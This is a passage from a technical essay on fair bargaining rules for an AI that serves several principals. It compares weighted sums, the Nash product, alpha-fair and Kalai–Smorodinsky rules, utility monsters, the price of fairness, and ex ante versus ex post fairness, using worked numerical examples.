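When stakes vary, principals can gain by giving way on one decision in return for another. Armstrong argues that a bargaining rule applied separately to each decision misses these gains. Suppose A and B divide two resources. The first is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and the second is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. If A gets a share x of the first resource, the Nash product for that resource alone is 10x(1−x), which is largest at an even split. The same goes for the second resource, so each principal gets half of both,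 worth 5.5. If A instead takes all of the first resource and B all of the second, each gets 10.

Taking turns has a similar problem. In Bai and Gölz's simulations, having agents take turns picking items reliably produced envy-free divisions when there were about 100 items or more. But except when there were very few items, the agents could almost always have improved on the result by trading afterward.

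Armstrong's general argument is about decisions that are independent, meaning that what a principal wins in one doesn't affect the value of what it could win in another. (A left shoe and a right shoe would not be independent.) It has two parts:

1. If the AI maximizes a weighted sum with the same positive weights in every decision, it also maximizes the weighted sum of the principals' totals. No other policy can then be better for both principals, since it would have a higher sum.
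2. Conversely, every efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum of the totals for some set of weights. If it failed to maximize that sum in one of the decisions, changing that decision alone would raise the overall sum, which is impossible.

An efficient policy therefore trades the principals' utilities at the same rate in every decision, whatever rule was used to choose the policy. If two decisions used different rates, as the even splits in the example do, both principals could gain if each gave up some utility in one decision in exchange for more in the other. The argument also holds if only one of the decisions will come up and nobody yet knows which, except that the principals' totals are then expected utilities.

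The economist Roger Myerson had proved a related theorem decades earlier in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), which considers whether a group should choose before or after it learns how some uncertainty turns out. He showed that a rule must be utilitarian if it always picks an efficient point and satisfies a linearity condition, which he interpreted in terms of this timing. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* similarly derives a specific sum. Nash based his product on four axioms, one of which requires that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. Replacing this axiom with a weak form of linearity leads to a rule that maximizes the sum of the parties' proportional gains.

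### The case for the sum when every rule covers the whole policy

In the example with two resources, the waste comes from dividing each resource separately, not from the Nash product. Maximizing the product over the whole policy selects the trade. Each resource contributes at most 10, so the principals' totals add up to at most 20. Their product is therefore at most 100, and it reaches 100 only if both totals are 10. This happens when A takes all of the first resource and B takes all of the second, which an equally weighted sum also selects.

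Any rule for combining the principals' utilities should therefore apply to the AI's whole policy. Armstrong's argument then gives no reason to prefer the sum to other rules that pick an efficient point. It shows that a sum with some set of weights would pick the same point, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. Armstrong acknowledges that the parties have to bargain at the start over the exchange rate between their utilities, and says they could use Nash's rule to do so.

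Combining decisions does not make a weighted sum favor a compromise if the relative stakes are always the same. If two resources are each worth 1 to both principals, the frontier of total utilities is a straight line, as it is for one resource, and no choice of weights makes a compromise the unique maximum. Maximizing the Nash product gives each principal a total of 1.

Armstrong's other argument in *Gains from trade* assumes that a party doesn't know whom it will bargain with, and is as likely to be in one position as in its mirror image. Under the sum rule, it gets x in one case and y in the other, so it expects (x+y)/2. A rule that gives both sides an equal gain h can't do better, because the sum rule picks the outcome with the highest total, so x+y is at least 2h.

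A commenter replied with a case in which Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more resources than she does, or Dave, who has almost none. All three have linear utilities. Under Armstrong's rule, Alice loses everything if she meets Carol and gains very little if she meets Dave. Armstrong answered that he had been assuming maximum ignorance, and that Alice would prefer other rules in this situation, including Nash's. The principals of a shared AI usually know roughly how they compare with one another, so their situation is more often like Alice's than like the maximum ignorance Armstrong assumed.

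The sum does have a practical advantage over the Nash product, because its result doesn't depend on how the decisions are grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who finds two moral theories equally credible. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The first theory gives most weight to the donation and ranks killing the one slightly above letting two die. The second gives most weight to not killing and ranks helping the homeless slightly above reducing extinction risk.

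If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she flips a coin for both, which gives each theory an expected utility of 0 on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scale. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This combination has a utility of 9 under each theory, compared with 10 for the combination that theory ranks highest. An equally weighted sum selects that 9-point combination whether Jenny considers the choices separately or together.

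Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against Nash's rule, because nobody can model every decision they will ever face and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. This is a serious difficulty, but an AI that faces a fairly predictable stream of decisions can reduce it. It can apply Nash's rule to a forecast of the whole stream, work out which weights would lead to the same policy, and then use those weights in each decision. If the forecast is wrong, the weights will be wrong too. Bai and Gölz's method has a similar structure, but it aims for equal chances of winning an item instead of the largest Nash product. Nearly all of its computing time goes into finding the multipliers, after which it can assign items quickly.

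### Principals who care about only one situation

Applying a concave rule to the whole policy can still leave a principal with nothing in a particular situation. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, gives the example of a person who wants to save the world and to play video games. He treats the two goals as bargaining parties, giving two thirds of the power to saving the world and one third to games.

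The person might be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and effort spent on saving the world achieves i times as much in world i as in world 1. Before finding out which world it is, the person chooses the fraction of time p_i to spend on saving the world in each. With the unequal powers, Nash's rule maximizes

(p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5)² × (5 − p1 − p2 − p3 − p4 − p5).

The first factor measures progress on saving the world and the second measures time spent playing, both totaled over the five worlds. The person reaches the maximum, 12² × 2 = 288, by only playing games in worlds 1 and 2 and only working on saving the world in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Each world is all or nothing even though the rule is concave. This fits Armstrong's result, because an efficient policy has to use one exchange rate everywhere, and in each world that rate favors one activity or the other.

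This is a good bargain if both goals depend on totals across all five worlds. Garrabrant thinks saving the world may be such a goal, but playing games is not. Someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are actually in, and extra games in some other possible world don't make up for missing it. He therefore replaces the single gaming party with five, one for each world, and gives each a fifteenth of the total power. Nash's rule now sets p_i to (i−1)/i, so the person spends all their time on games in world 1, half in world 2, a third in world 3, a quarter in world 4 and a fifth in world 5. Progress on saving the world falls from 12 to 10.

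Replacing one gaming party with five makes no such difference to a weighted sum. If the five parties have equal weights, their utilities add up to the same total as before, so maximizing the sum still devotes each world entirely to one activity, except where there is a tie. In any world devoted to saving the world, the gaming party there gets nothing, and it doesn't benefit from games in other worlds.

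Stakes that vary from one decision to the next can therefore produce a compromise only among principals who have a stake in many of the decisions. An AI that manages a clinic's calendar might settle thousands of conflicts, each between a different pair of patients. A patient who needs only one appointment and loses the last free hour gets nothing from the hours that other patients win.

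## How the Nash product and other concave rules reach the middle

A weighted sum reaches a corner on a flat frontier because a unit of a principal's utility counts the same no matter how little that principal has left. Under a *concave rule*, a gain to a principal counts for less the more that principal already has. The Nash product is a concave rule, although this isn't obvious from its formula.

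### A claim that grows with neglect

Let gA and gB be the principals' gains over the disagreement point. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and it rises whenever the product does, so maximizing gA·gB is the same as maximizing

log gA + log gB.

A small addition to A's gain, gA, raises the sum of the logarithms of the gains at the rate 1/gA. At any given point, the Nash product therefore works like a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is 1 divided by its gain. If B's gain is a tenth of A's, a unit for B counts ten times as much as a unit for A. As B's gain shrinks toward zero, its weight grows without limit, so at some point taking a little more from B must lower the Nash product.

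In the divisible example, the product is x(1−x), which is 0 at both ends and highest at x = 1/2. Builders who want to favor A can use bargaining weights, w for A and 1−w for B, and maximize

w·log gA + (1−w)·log gB.

The two rates are now w/x and (1−w)/(1−x), which are equal at x = w. A weight of 0.51 therefore gives A 51% of the resource, whereas the weighted sum gave A all of it.

Diminishing returns don't change this result if both principals have them to the same degree. Suppose again that a share x is worth x^a to its owner. The logarithm of x^a is a·log x, so the exponent multiplies both terms equally and doesn't affect which split is best. With a = 0.9 and w = 0.6, the weighted sum left B with less than 2% of the resource, while the Nash product leaves B with 40%, as it does for every other a.

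If the principals' exponents differ, the one with the steeper diminishing returns gets less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which treats bargaining solutions as objectives for learning agents, gives an example in which A's utility equals its share and B's is the square root of its share. If A's share is x, the product x·√(1−x) is highest at x = 2/3, so B gets only a third. B would rather have a modest share for certain than gamble on a large one, and maximizing the product gives it less as a result.

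### The three fixed options

With b = 0.6 and equal weights, the middle option has a product of 0.36. A coin flip between the favorites has a product of 0.25, and each favorite has a product of 0, so the AI chooses the middle option.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, maximizing the weighted sum selects A's favorite. Suppose the AI instead maximizes the Nash product with the same weights, picking A's favorite with probability p and the middle option otherwise. Then uA = 0.6 + 0.4p and uB = 0.6(1−p). In the log of the product, raising p increases A's term at the rate 0.7 × 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4p) and lowers B's term at the rate 0.3/(1−p). The rates are equal at p = 0.25, so the AI picks the middle option with probability 0.75 and A's favorite with probability 0.25. The expected utilities are (0.7, 0.45), although B gets nothing one time in four.

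Both rules select the middle option with certainty when the weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that interval, the weighted sum jumps to one principal's favorite, while the Nash product moves gradually along the frontier. Under the Nash product, when w is above 0.6, A's expected utility is w and B's is 1.5(1−w), so a small error in the weights causes only a small error in the result.

### Nash's axioms

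Nash didn't start from the product. He listed conditions that a fair bargain between two equally skilled parties should meet, and showed that only one rule meets them all:

1. The result is efficient, so no other feasible point is better for both parties.
2. The result doesn't depend on the zero or the unit chosen for either party's utility.
3. If the feasible set is symmetric between the parties, they gain equally.
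4. If the parties would choose a certain point from a large feasible set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. This condition is known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

To prove this, we set both zeros at the disagreement point and choose units so that the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have uA + uB above 2. If one did, the whole line from (1, 1) to it would be feasible, and a small step along that line would raise the product above its maximum, since near (1, 1) the product changes at the same rate as the sum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line uA + uB = 2. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require choosing (1, 1). By the fourth condition, (1, 1) is still the choice when the extra points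 are removed.

Nash's fourth condition is the disputed one. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff imagines Abe and Bea dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe is full after two thirds. If Abe also wanted all of it, symmetry would give each of them half. His smaller appetite only removes options in which he enjoys more than two thirds of the serving, so under Nash's condition the split stays even. Abe then gets 75% of what he wants, and Bea gets 50%.

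Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains the usual complaint that the condition requires the same choice even when removing options has shifted the balance of bargaining power. Nakamura adds that the complaint loses its force if a welfare function is given from outside. This is the case for an AI whose builders have written down its objective. An AI that maximizes a fixed score satisfies the condition because deleting options that didn't win can't change the winner.

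### What each principal is sure to get

Engineers who allocate bandwidth know the Nash product as *proportional fairness*. The name comes from a property that *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses to define it. For any move from the chosen point to another feasible point, the parties' changes, each measured as a percentage of that party's current gain, add up to zero or less. In the three-option example, moving from the middle option to A's favorite raises A's utility by 67% and lowers B's by 100%, for a total of −33%.

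This property puts a floor under each principal's result. Suppose the AI moved from the Nash point to A's best feasible point. B could lose at most 100% of its gain, so A can't be able to gain more than 100%. Hence A already has at least half of the most it could ever get, and so does B. With n principals of equal weight, each is sure of at least 1/n of its best result, and with unequal weights each is sure of a fraction equal to its weight. The result (0.7, 0.45) meets this standard with nothing to spare for A and with 0.15 to spare for B. A weighted sum offers no such floor. (The floor applies to expected utilities, measured from the disagreement point, and it assumes that lotteries are available.)

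Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that replacing one party with two identical ones that split its weight doesn't change the weighted product, because the exponents on their identical gains add up to the original weight. If the builders instead give every registered principal an equal weight, a side can get more by registering duplicates. For example, if two principals both benefit fully from A's share x, the product becomes x²(1−x), and their side gets two thirds of the resource instead of half.

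### The family from the sum to max-min

The logarithm is one member of a family of concave rules. Each member adds up the terms

g^(1−α)/(1−α),

where α is zero or more and the logarithm takes over at α = 1. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to rank distributions of income by how much one dislikes inequality. A principal's marginal weight is 1/g^α. At α = 0, every unit counts equally and the rule is the plain sum. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets α as setting an exchange rate between the better-off and the worse-off. If A has nine times as much as B, one more unit for B makes up for a loss to A of 3 units at α = 0.5, 9 units at α = 1 and 81 units at α = 2. As α grows, the worst-off principal comes to matter more than everyone else together, and the rule approaches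 *max-min*, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible.

With weights w and 1−w in the divisible example, the two rates are equal when

x/(1−x) = (w/(1−w))^(1/α).

| α | A's share at w = 0.6 | A's share at w = 0.7 | A's share at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
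| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At α = 1, each principal's share matches its weight. At α = 0.1, the AI still chooses an allocation close to a corner, just as it did under the weighted sum when the principals themselves had slightly diminishing returns. Large values of α make the shares too equal if the builders meant them to reflect the weights. At α = 10, a principal with nine times the other's weight gets only 55%.

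Any α above zero breaks the ties that made weighted sums useless on a flat frontier. Suppose two different points tied for the highest score. The point halfway between them is also feasible, and it would score higher than both because each term is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between two different gains is above the average of its values at those gains. So only one combination of expected utilities can be best, though several policies may produce it.

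A strictly concave rule ensures that everyone gets something only if a principal's marginal weight becomes infinite as its gain approaches zero, as 1/g^α does. The rule that adds up log(1+g) is strictly concave, but its marginal weight at zero is only 1. With w = 0.7 in the divisible example, this rule gives A everything, because the last small amount adds 0.7/2 = 0.35 per unit when it goes to A and only 0.3 when it goes to B.

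Both guarantees assume lotteries or a divisible resource. In Tu and Juang's game with outcomes (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8), no weighted sum selects (4, 4) if the AI must make a definite choice. The Nash product doesn't select it either, because all three products are 16. An AI with α = 0.5 chooses one of the lopsided outcomes, while one with α = 2 chooses (4, 4). With definite choices and α below 1, a principal can end up with nothing. For example, an AI with α = 0.5 that is offered only (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) takes the first, which scores 2 against about 1.8. When α is at least 1, this can't happen if some option benefits everyone, because a gain of zero scores minus infinity.

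### Kalai–Smorodinsky and the search for a common scale

Max-min compares one principal's gain directly with another's, so it needs a common unit. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that in effect supplies one by measuring each party's gain as a fraction of the best that party could get. The rule gives both parties the largest equal fraction. In the divisible and three-option examples, with equal weights, it produces the same results as the Nash product. Where B's utility is the square root of its share, it sets x = √(1−x), which gives B 38% of the resource, compared with 33% under the Nash product and 25% under an unweighted sum. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Abe and Bea each get 60% of what they want.

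Under the Nash product, a party can lose when the feasible set grows. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this weakness, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to it. In the three-option example with b = 0.75, both rules choose the middle option. If the AI then discovers a fourth option, worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, the Nash product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so an AI using that rule switches and B falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives both parties about 0.77, through a lottery between the new option and B's favorite.

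B's complaint is understandable, but under the Nash product B gives up 0.05 so that A can gain 0.25, which seems reasonable because B will often be the one who gains from such discoveries. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has a weakness in common with range normalization: options that nobody would pick can influence the choice. With three or more parties, the rule may even pick an inefficient point, as Cao and colleagues note, citing Alvin Roth. A refinement avoids this by raising the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

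Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, build the common scale differently. They give each policy a score for each principal, equal to the fraction of all possible policies that the principal likes no better than that one, and then maximize the lower of the two scores. When B has the square-root utility, this gives an even split, because B ranks the splits in the same order as someone whose utility equals their share. But the scale ignores the principals' attitudes to lotteries, and it depends on how one counts policies. If half of all possible policies were minor variations on one plan, that plan would have a large influence on everyone's scores.

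### New units and new fallbacks

Within the family, only the Nash product (α = 1) is unaffected by a change of units. For other values of α, multiplying A's utility by k multiplies A's term by k^(1−α), which has the same effect as changing A's weight. With equal weights, and with A's utility running from 0 to 4 and B's from 0 to 1, the AI gives A 80% of the divisible resource at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 33% at α = 2. Max-min gives A only 20%, because that share is enough to make A's utility equal B's. A principal therefore gains by reporting larger numbers when α is below 1 and smaller numbers when α is above 1.

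The disagreement point is another matter. In the divisible example, the gains x−dA and 1−x−dB always add up to the same amount, so their product is highest when they are equal, at

x = (1 + dA − dB)/2.

If A could get 0.4 without an agreement and B would get nothing, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A would gain as much by lowering B's fallback as by raising its own, so principals who can affect the fallbacks have a reason to threaten each other.

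A badly chosen disagreement point can bring the corner solution back. Take again the option of destroying the resource, worth −1 to A and 0 to B. If the builders measure each principal's gains from that principal's worst possible outcome, the product becomes (x+1)(1−x) = 1−x². This is highest at x = 0, so B gets everything. A is already counted as having gained a full unit because the resource was not destroyed. The weight on A's utility grows without limit only as that utility approaches −1, so it doesn't keep A's share from falling to zero.

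Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates for the fallback point. The first is the worst available result for each party. The second is the expected result of random dictatorship, where each party's chance of deciding equals its weight. For b = 0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this second fallback is (0.7, 0.3), and the AI ends up at (0.77, 0.345) instead of the (0.7, 0.45) it reaches with the first. A's larger weight now counts in both the fallback and the exponent. The third candidate depends on something other than the shape of the feasible set, such as what would happen if the AI did nothing.

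When moral theories compete in one person's head, there is arguably no fact about what would happen without agreement. For the principals of a shared AI there often is one, such as what each would have without the system, and where it is known, it seems the better fallback from which to measure gains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers have to specify this fallback for each agent and usually leave it implicit. A builder who multiplies the principals' reward totals has in effect set each fallback at zero on the reward scale, whatever that zero happens to represent.

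Nalebuff questions whether to measure from the disagreement point at all. His company once negotiated with a much larger partner over how to split savings of $5 million. The partner proposed keeping $4 million because it needed more money to feel the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that a partner who cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million. The partner was comparing gains over no deal, while Nalebuff's side was comparing sacrifices from an ideal deal. On a straight frontier, Nash's axioms lead to the same even split from either starting point, but on a bent one the results can differ. If Abe and Bea measure what each gives up compared with their ideal, the axioms give Abe a third of the broccoli and Bea two thirds. Nalebuff concedes that the disagreement point can really happen, while both parties usually can't get their ideal at once.

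### Utility monsters

A *utility monster* is a party whose utility function leads a rule to devote almost everything to it. Scott Garrabrant describes one monster for the sum and one for max-min. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, so an AI that maximizes the sum spends its resources on cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility ranges only from zero to a tiny fraction of a unit. Under max-min, the AI spends its resources on raising Oscar's utility by that fraction, because he remains the worst off whatever it does. Since units are arbitrary, anyone can become either monster by rescaling their utility, but rescaling doesn't change which option maximizes the Nash product.

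Garrabrant also shows that, given the principals' weights and zero points, there are always units in which the Nash point is optimal under both the weighted sum and max-min, assuming that the AI may use lotteries and can benefit everyone at once. The proof, like Nash's, rescales the utilities so that everyone has exactly 1 at the Nash point. At a utility of 1, the logarithm of utility rises at the same rate as utility. So if another feasible point had a weighted average above 1, moving slightly toward it would raise the weighted sum of logarithms, which is impossible because the Nash point already maximizes that sum. The Nash point therefore maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. It also satisfies max-min, because a point that gave everyone more than 1 would have a weighted average above 1.

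The three-option example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 illustrates the agreement. The Nash point is (0.7, 0.45), and dividing A's utility by 0.7 and B's by 0.45 turns the weighted sum into uA + (2/3)uB. Both the middle option and A's favorite then score 1, as does every lottery between them, including the Nash point. Maximizing the sum therefore allows the compromise but doesn't select it uniquely, as is usual on a flat stretch. Max-min selects only the Nash point, because every other feasible point gives A or B a rescaled utility below 1.

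One can't use this to settle the units in advance, because finding them requires knowing the Nash point first. Garrabrant cares because the Nash product needs only the weights and the zero points, which he sees some hope of settling in a principled way. He sees no such hope for the units.

### What the compromise costs

Ignoring units is a drawback when the units are meaningful. Hospitals count years of healthy life and airlines count minutes of delay, and these can be added across people. The *price of fairness* is the fraction of the largest possible total that an AI gives up by choosing a fair point over the one that maximizes the sum.

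For n parties whose best results are equally good, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved in 2011 that the Nash product costs at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

of the total. That is 8.6% for two parties, 25% for four and 81% for a hundred. Cao and colleagues showed that the bound is exact when n is a square number and slightly too high otherwise. For two parties, the true worst case is (2−√3)/4, or about 6.7%. It occurs when the frontier follows the line 0.732·uA + uB = 1, with neither utility above 1. The sum is then highest at (1, 0.27) and the Nash product at (0.68, 0.5), for totals of about 1.27 and 1.18.

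The 81% loss is less alarming given how each rule divides the resource. In a worst case with a hundred parties, ten each need a tenth of the resource to be fully satisfied, and the other ninety each need all of it. Maximizing the sum fully satisfies the ten and gives the ninety nothing, for a total utility of 10. Maximizing the Nash product gives everyone a hundredth of the resource, for a total of 1.9.

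Other values of α shift this balance. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, found that the worst-case fraction of the maximum total utility that remains shrinks with n in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). This rate is 1/√n for the Nash product (α = 1) and approaches 1/n as the rule nears max-min. They suggest that a manager use these worst cases to choose α once and keep it for all later decisions, because competing parties would fight over any value chosen case by case.

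Even two parties can lose much more if their best results are unequal. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* has an example in which Alice and Bob split a pile of tokens. With 100 tokens, each worth a penny to Alice and $10 million to Bob, both the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give them 50 each. Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million, so half of a possible $1 billion is lost. Half is the most that two parties can lose under the Nash product, because each is sure of at least half of its best result. The Nash product gives the same split when Bob merely writes his utilities in larger numbers.

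The post proposes enlarging the feasible set by letting Bob pay Alice. He should then take all the tokens and give her a share of the money. Every division of the $1 billion becomes feasible, so the frontier, measured in money, is a straight line with slope −1. The Nash product is highest at the line's midpoint, where each gets $500 million. Nash had likewise concluded in 1950 that when money is available and both parties value it at a constant rate, they should strike the bargain with the largest total and use payments to equalize their profits.

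Some readers of the post doubted that $500 million is Alice's fair share. One observed that she would get the same amount if she could redeem tokens for $10 million each herself, so lacking that ability doesn't reduce her share. Another argued that she shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could get from the tokens alone. The post's author replied that the $1 billion exists only if both agree, which makes their positions symmetric, but accepted that Bob should first recover his costs if he had paid a lot for his ability to redeem tokens. The dispute is about where the disagreement point lies and who deserves what. The payments don't settle it, but they ensure that any agreement between Alice and Bob divides $1 billion instead of half that.

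Side payments require something that all the principals value at a roughly constant rate and have enough of. Bertsimas and colleagues note that many allocation problems don't allow such compensation. A transplant program can't let one patient pay another for a kidney, so an AI that allocates kidneys has to accept either the loss in total years of life or that some patients will get very little.

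## A fair chance or a fair outcome: where the concavity has to sit

"Maximize the Nash product" names two different objectives once chance is involved, because an AI can average over chance either before or after it applies the concave function. Write u for the principals' utilities, E for an average over chance, and W for the concave function, such as the sum of logarithms. A *rule on expected utilities* maximizes

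W(E[u]),

which depends only on each principal's prospects. A *rule on outcomes* maximizes

E[W(u)],

which scores what the principals receive in each possible outcome and then averages the scores. Nash's own solution is a rule on expected utilities.

A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging over outcomes. For a concave W, E[W(u)] is never larger than W(E[u]), and it is usually smaller when the principals' utilities vary from one outcome to another. Researchers who train agents on several rewards call W(E[u]) "scalarized expected returns" and E[W(u)] "expected scalarized returns". Economists speak of judging welfare ex ante (before the uncertainty resolves) or ex post (after it resolves), and Myerson called the difference the timing effect.

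### Same prospects, different outcomes

In the divisible example, an even split and a fair coin flip for the whole resource give each principal the same expected utility. A rule that applies W to expected utilities therefore scores them equally, whatever W is, so an AI that maximizes the Nash product of expected utilities may choose either. A rule that applies W to the utilities in each outcome can score them differently. If W adds up square roots, the split scores 2√0.5, or about 1.41, while the flip scores 1 however the coin lands. If W adds up logarithms, the flip scores minus infinity.

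The tie also breaks if dividing the resource wastes any of it, and an AI that applies the rule to expected utilities then flips the coin. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare the coin flip with a sure outcome that gives each user slightly less than half. They score results by the geometric mean, which for two users is √(uA·uB). Applied to expected utilities, it gives the flip 0.5 and the sure outcome slightly less, even though the geometric mean of what the users receive from the flip is always 0. Fan and colleagues applied the rule to outcomes for their own agents because they didn't want to call a policy fair if it was unfair in every run and balanced out only on average.

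If a share x is worth x^0.9 to each principal, half the resource is worth about 0.54, more than the 0.5 expected from the flip. Both principals therefore prefer the split, and the rule on expected utilities selects it. In the three-option example with equal weights, this rule selects the middle option whenever b is above 1/2. It delivers a compromise if the principals themselves prefer one to a gamble for everything, but on a flat frontier they are indifferent between the two.

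Unequal weights bring the gamble back even when the compromise is good. With b = 0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, maximizing the Nash product of expected utilities leaves B with nothing one time in four. If the AI instead averages the weighted logarithms of the outcomes, it always picks the middle option, because any chance of a zero for B makes the average negative infinity. If it averages weighted square roots, the middle option scores √0.6, or about 0.77, and A's favorite scores 0.7. The AI therefore picks the middle option until A's weight reaches about 0.77, then jumps to A's favorite. Like a weighted sum, a rule applied to outcomes takes the expectation last, so it can also jump when there are only a few fixed options.

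Max-min has the same two readings. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), on where to place a public facility, compares the largest expected cost to any person with the expected value of the largest cost. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a one-kilometer street. If a coin flip decides which end gets the facility, each expects to walk half a kilometer, the same as if it stood in the middle, but one of them will walk the whole kilometer.

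### A taxi that serves one group at a time

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all three objectives lead to different choices. An agent can produce returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). A weighted sum with unequal weights is highest for the lopsided option that favors the side with more weight. The sum of the logarithms of the expected returns is highest for an even lottery between the two lopsided options, which gives each side an expected return of 5, for a product of 25. The average of the logarithms of the actual returns is highest for (4, 4), whose product is 16, compared with 9 for each lopsided option.

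They also trained agents to drive a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the agent that applied the rule to outcomes consistently served both groups in each episode, while the agent that applied it to expected utilities served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one case, when the taxi had already served the first group three times, the first agent switched to the second group and the other agent stayed with the first. So an optimizer can choose the coin flip in practice.

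Kim and colleagues propose a compromise between the two rules, with a setting that runs from 0, where all the concavity applies to outcomes, to 1, where it all applies to expected returns. Of the three options above, (4, 4) is best when the setting is below 0.5 and the coin flip is best when it is above. In the taxi task, as the setting increased, episodes that served one group gradually replaced episodes that served both.

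### How much counts as one outcome

A lottery matters less if the AI draws it often. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos every day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can reasonably care about averages, since its results will be close to them. The patient gets only one result, and if it is bad, a good average over many patients doesn't make up for it.

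Suppose an AI gives one free hour a day to either A or B for 30 days, and each principal's utility is the number of hours it gets. A single coin flip for the whole period gives each an expected 15 hours, and so does a fresh flip every day, so the rule on expected utilities ranks the two plans equally. With daily flips, however, there is a 96% chance that both principals get at least 10 hours, whereas a single flip leaves one of them with none.

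For a rule on outcomes, the builders have to choose the period over which to measure an outcome. If the AI adds the square roots of the principals' hours separately for each day, every schedule scores 30 over the month, even one that gives A all the hours, because each day has one winner and one loser. If it first totals each principal's hours over the month, 15 hours each scores about 7.7 and 30 hours for A scores about 5.5. A longer period gives the AI more room to make up for earlier losses, but a principal may have to wait longer for its turn.

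There may be no single right timescale on which to apply the nonlinear function. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, while smaller doses can build up and cause harm over a month or over years. The company should limit all three kinds of harm, but the usual methods apply the function on only one timescale.

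### When the AI overrides everyone

A serious drawback of the rule on outcomes is that it can choose an option that every principal likes less than an available alternative. Suppose the AI can either flip a fair coin between utilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) or give both principals 0.45 for certain. Both prefer the flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The sum of logarithms is about −2.41 however the coin lands and about −1.60 for the sure option, so an AI that averages the logarithms of outcomes chooses the sure option. An AI that applies the logarithms to expected utilities chooses the flip, which scores about −1.39 under that rule.

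The sacrifice can be much larger than 0.05. With logarithms, the AI would accept any sure amount above 0.3 each, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 × 0.1. With square roots, it would accept anything above 0.4 each. If the flip is between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the AI with logarithms would accept even a sure 0.01 each, which is a fiftieth of what the flip is worth to each principal. With square roots, the sure amount would have to be above 0.25 each.

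*AETDICE*'s three returns have this feature too, since both sides expect 5 from the lottery but get 4 from the option that the rule on outcomes selects. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that a concave rule on outcomes can select an inefficient policy even in a single decision and even if the rule always rewards a gain to either side. This happens in the three-option example with b = 0.4. Under the square-root rule, the middle option scores 2√0.4, or about 1.26, and each favorite scores 1, so the AI picks the middle option even though a coin flip between the favorites offers both principals more in expectation.

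An example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) shows how the two rules treat a loser. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money, and each person values one unit at 2 and both at 3. Flipping a coin for the health and giving each person one unit of money maximizes the product of expected utilities, at 7 each and a product of 49. After the flip, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2. Giving the loser all the money instead would make the utilities 10 and 3 and raise their product from 24 to 30, so compensating the loser is better under a rule that maximizes the product of actual utilities. But before the flip, each person expects only 6.5 from that plan, so both prefer the first one.

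Whether the AI should override its principals depends on how much weight their agreement deserves. Both accept the flip before the draw, but the loser ends up with 0.1 and would then rather have had 0.45. That matters to anyone who thinks an AI is responsible for how people end up. But both principals knew that one of them would lose, and they had already counted that in the 0.5. If they can say directly that they want the flip, it is hard to see whom the AI would be acting for by refusing. If the AI has only estimated their attitudes to risk, a gap between 0.5 and 0.45 is weaker evidence of what they want.

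### Risk that creates no inequality

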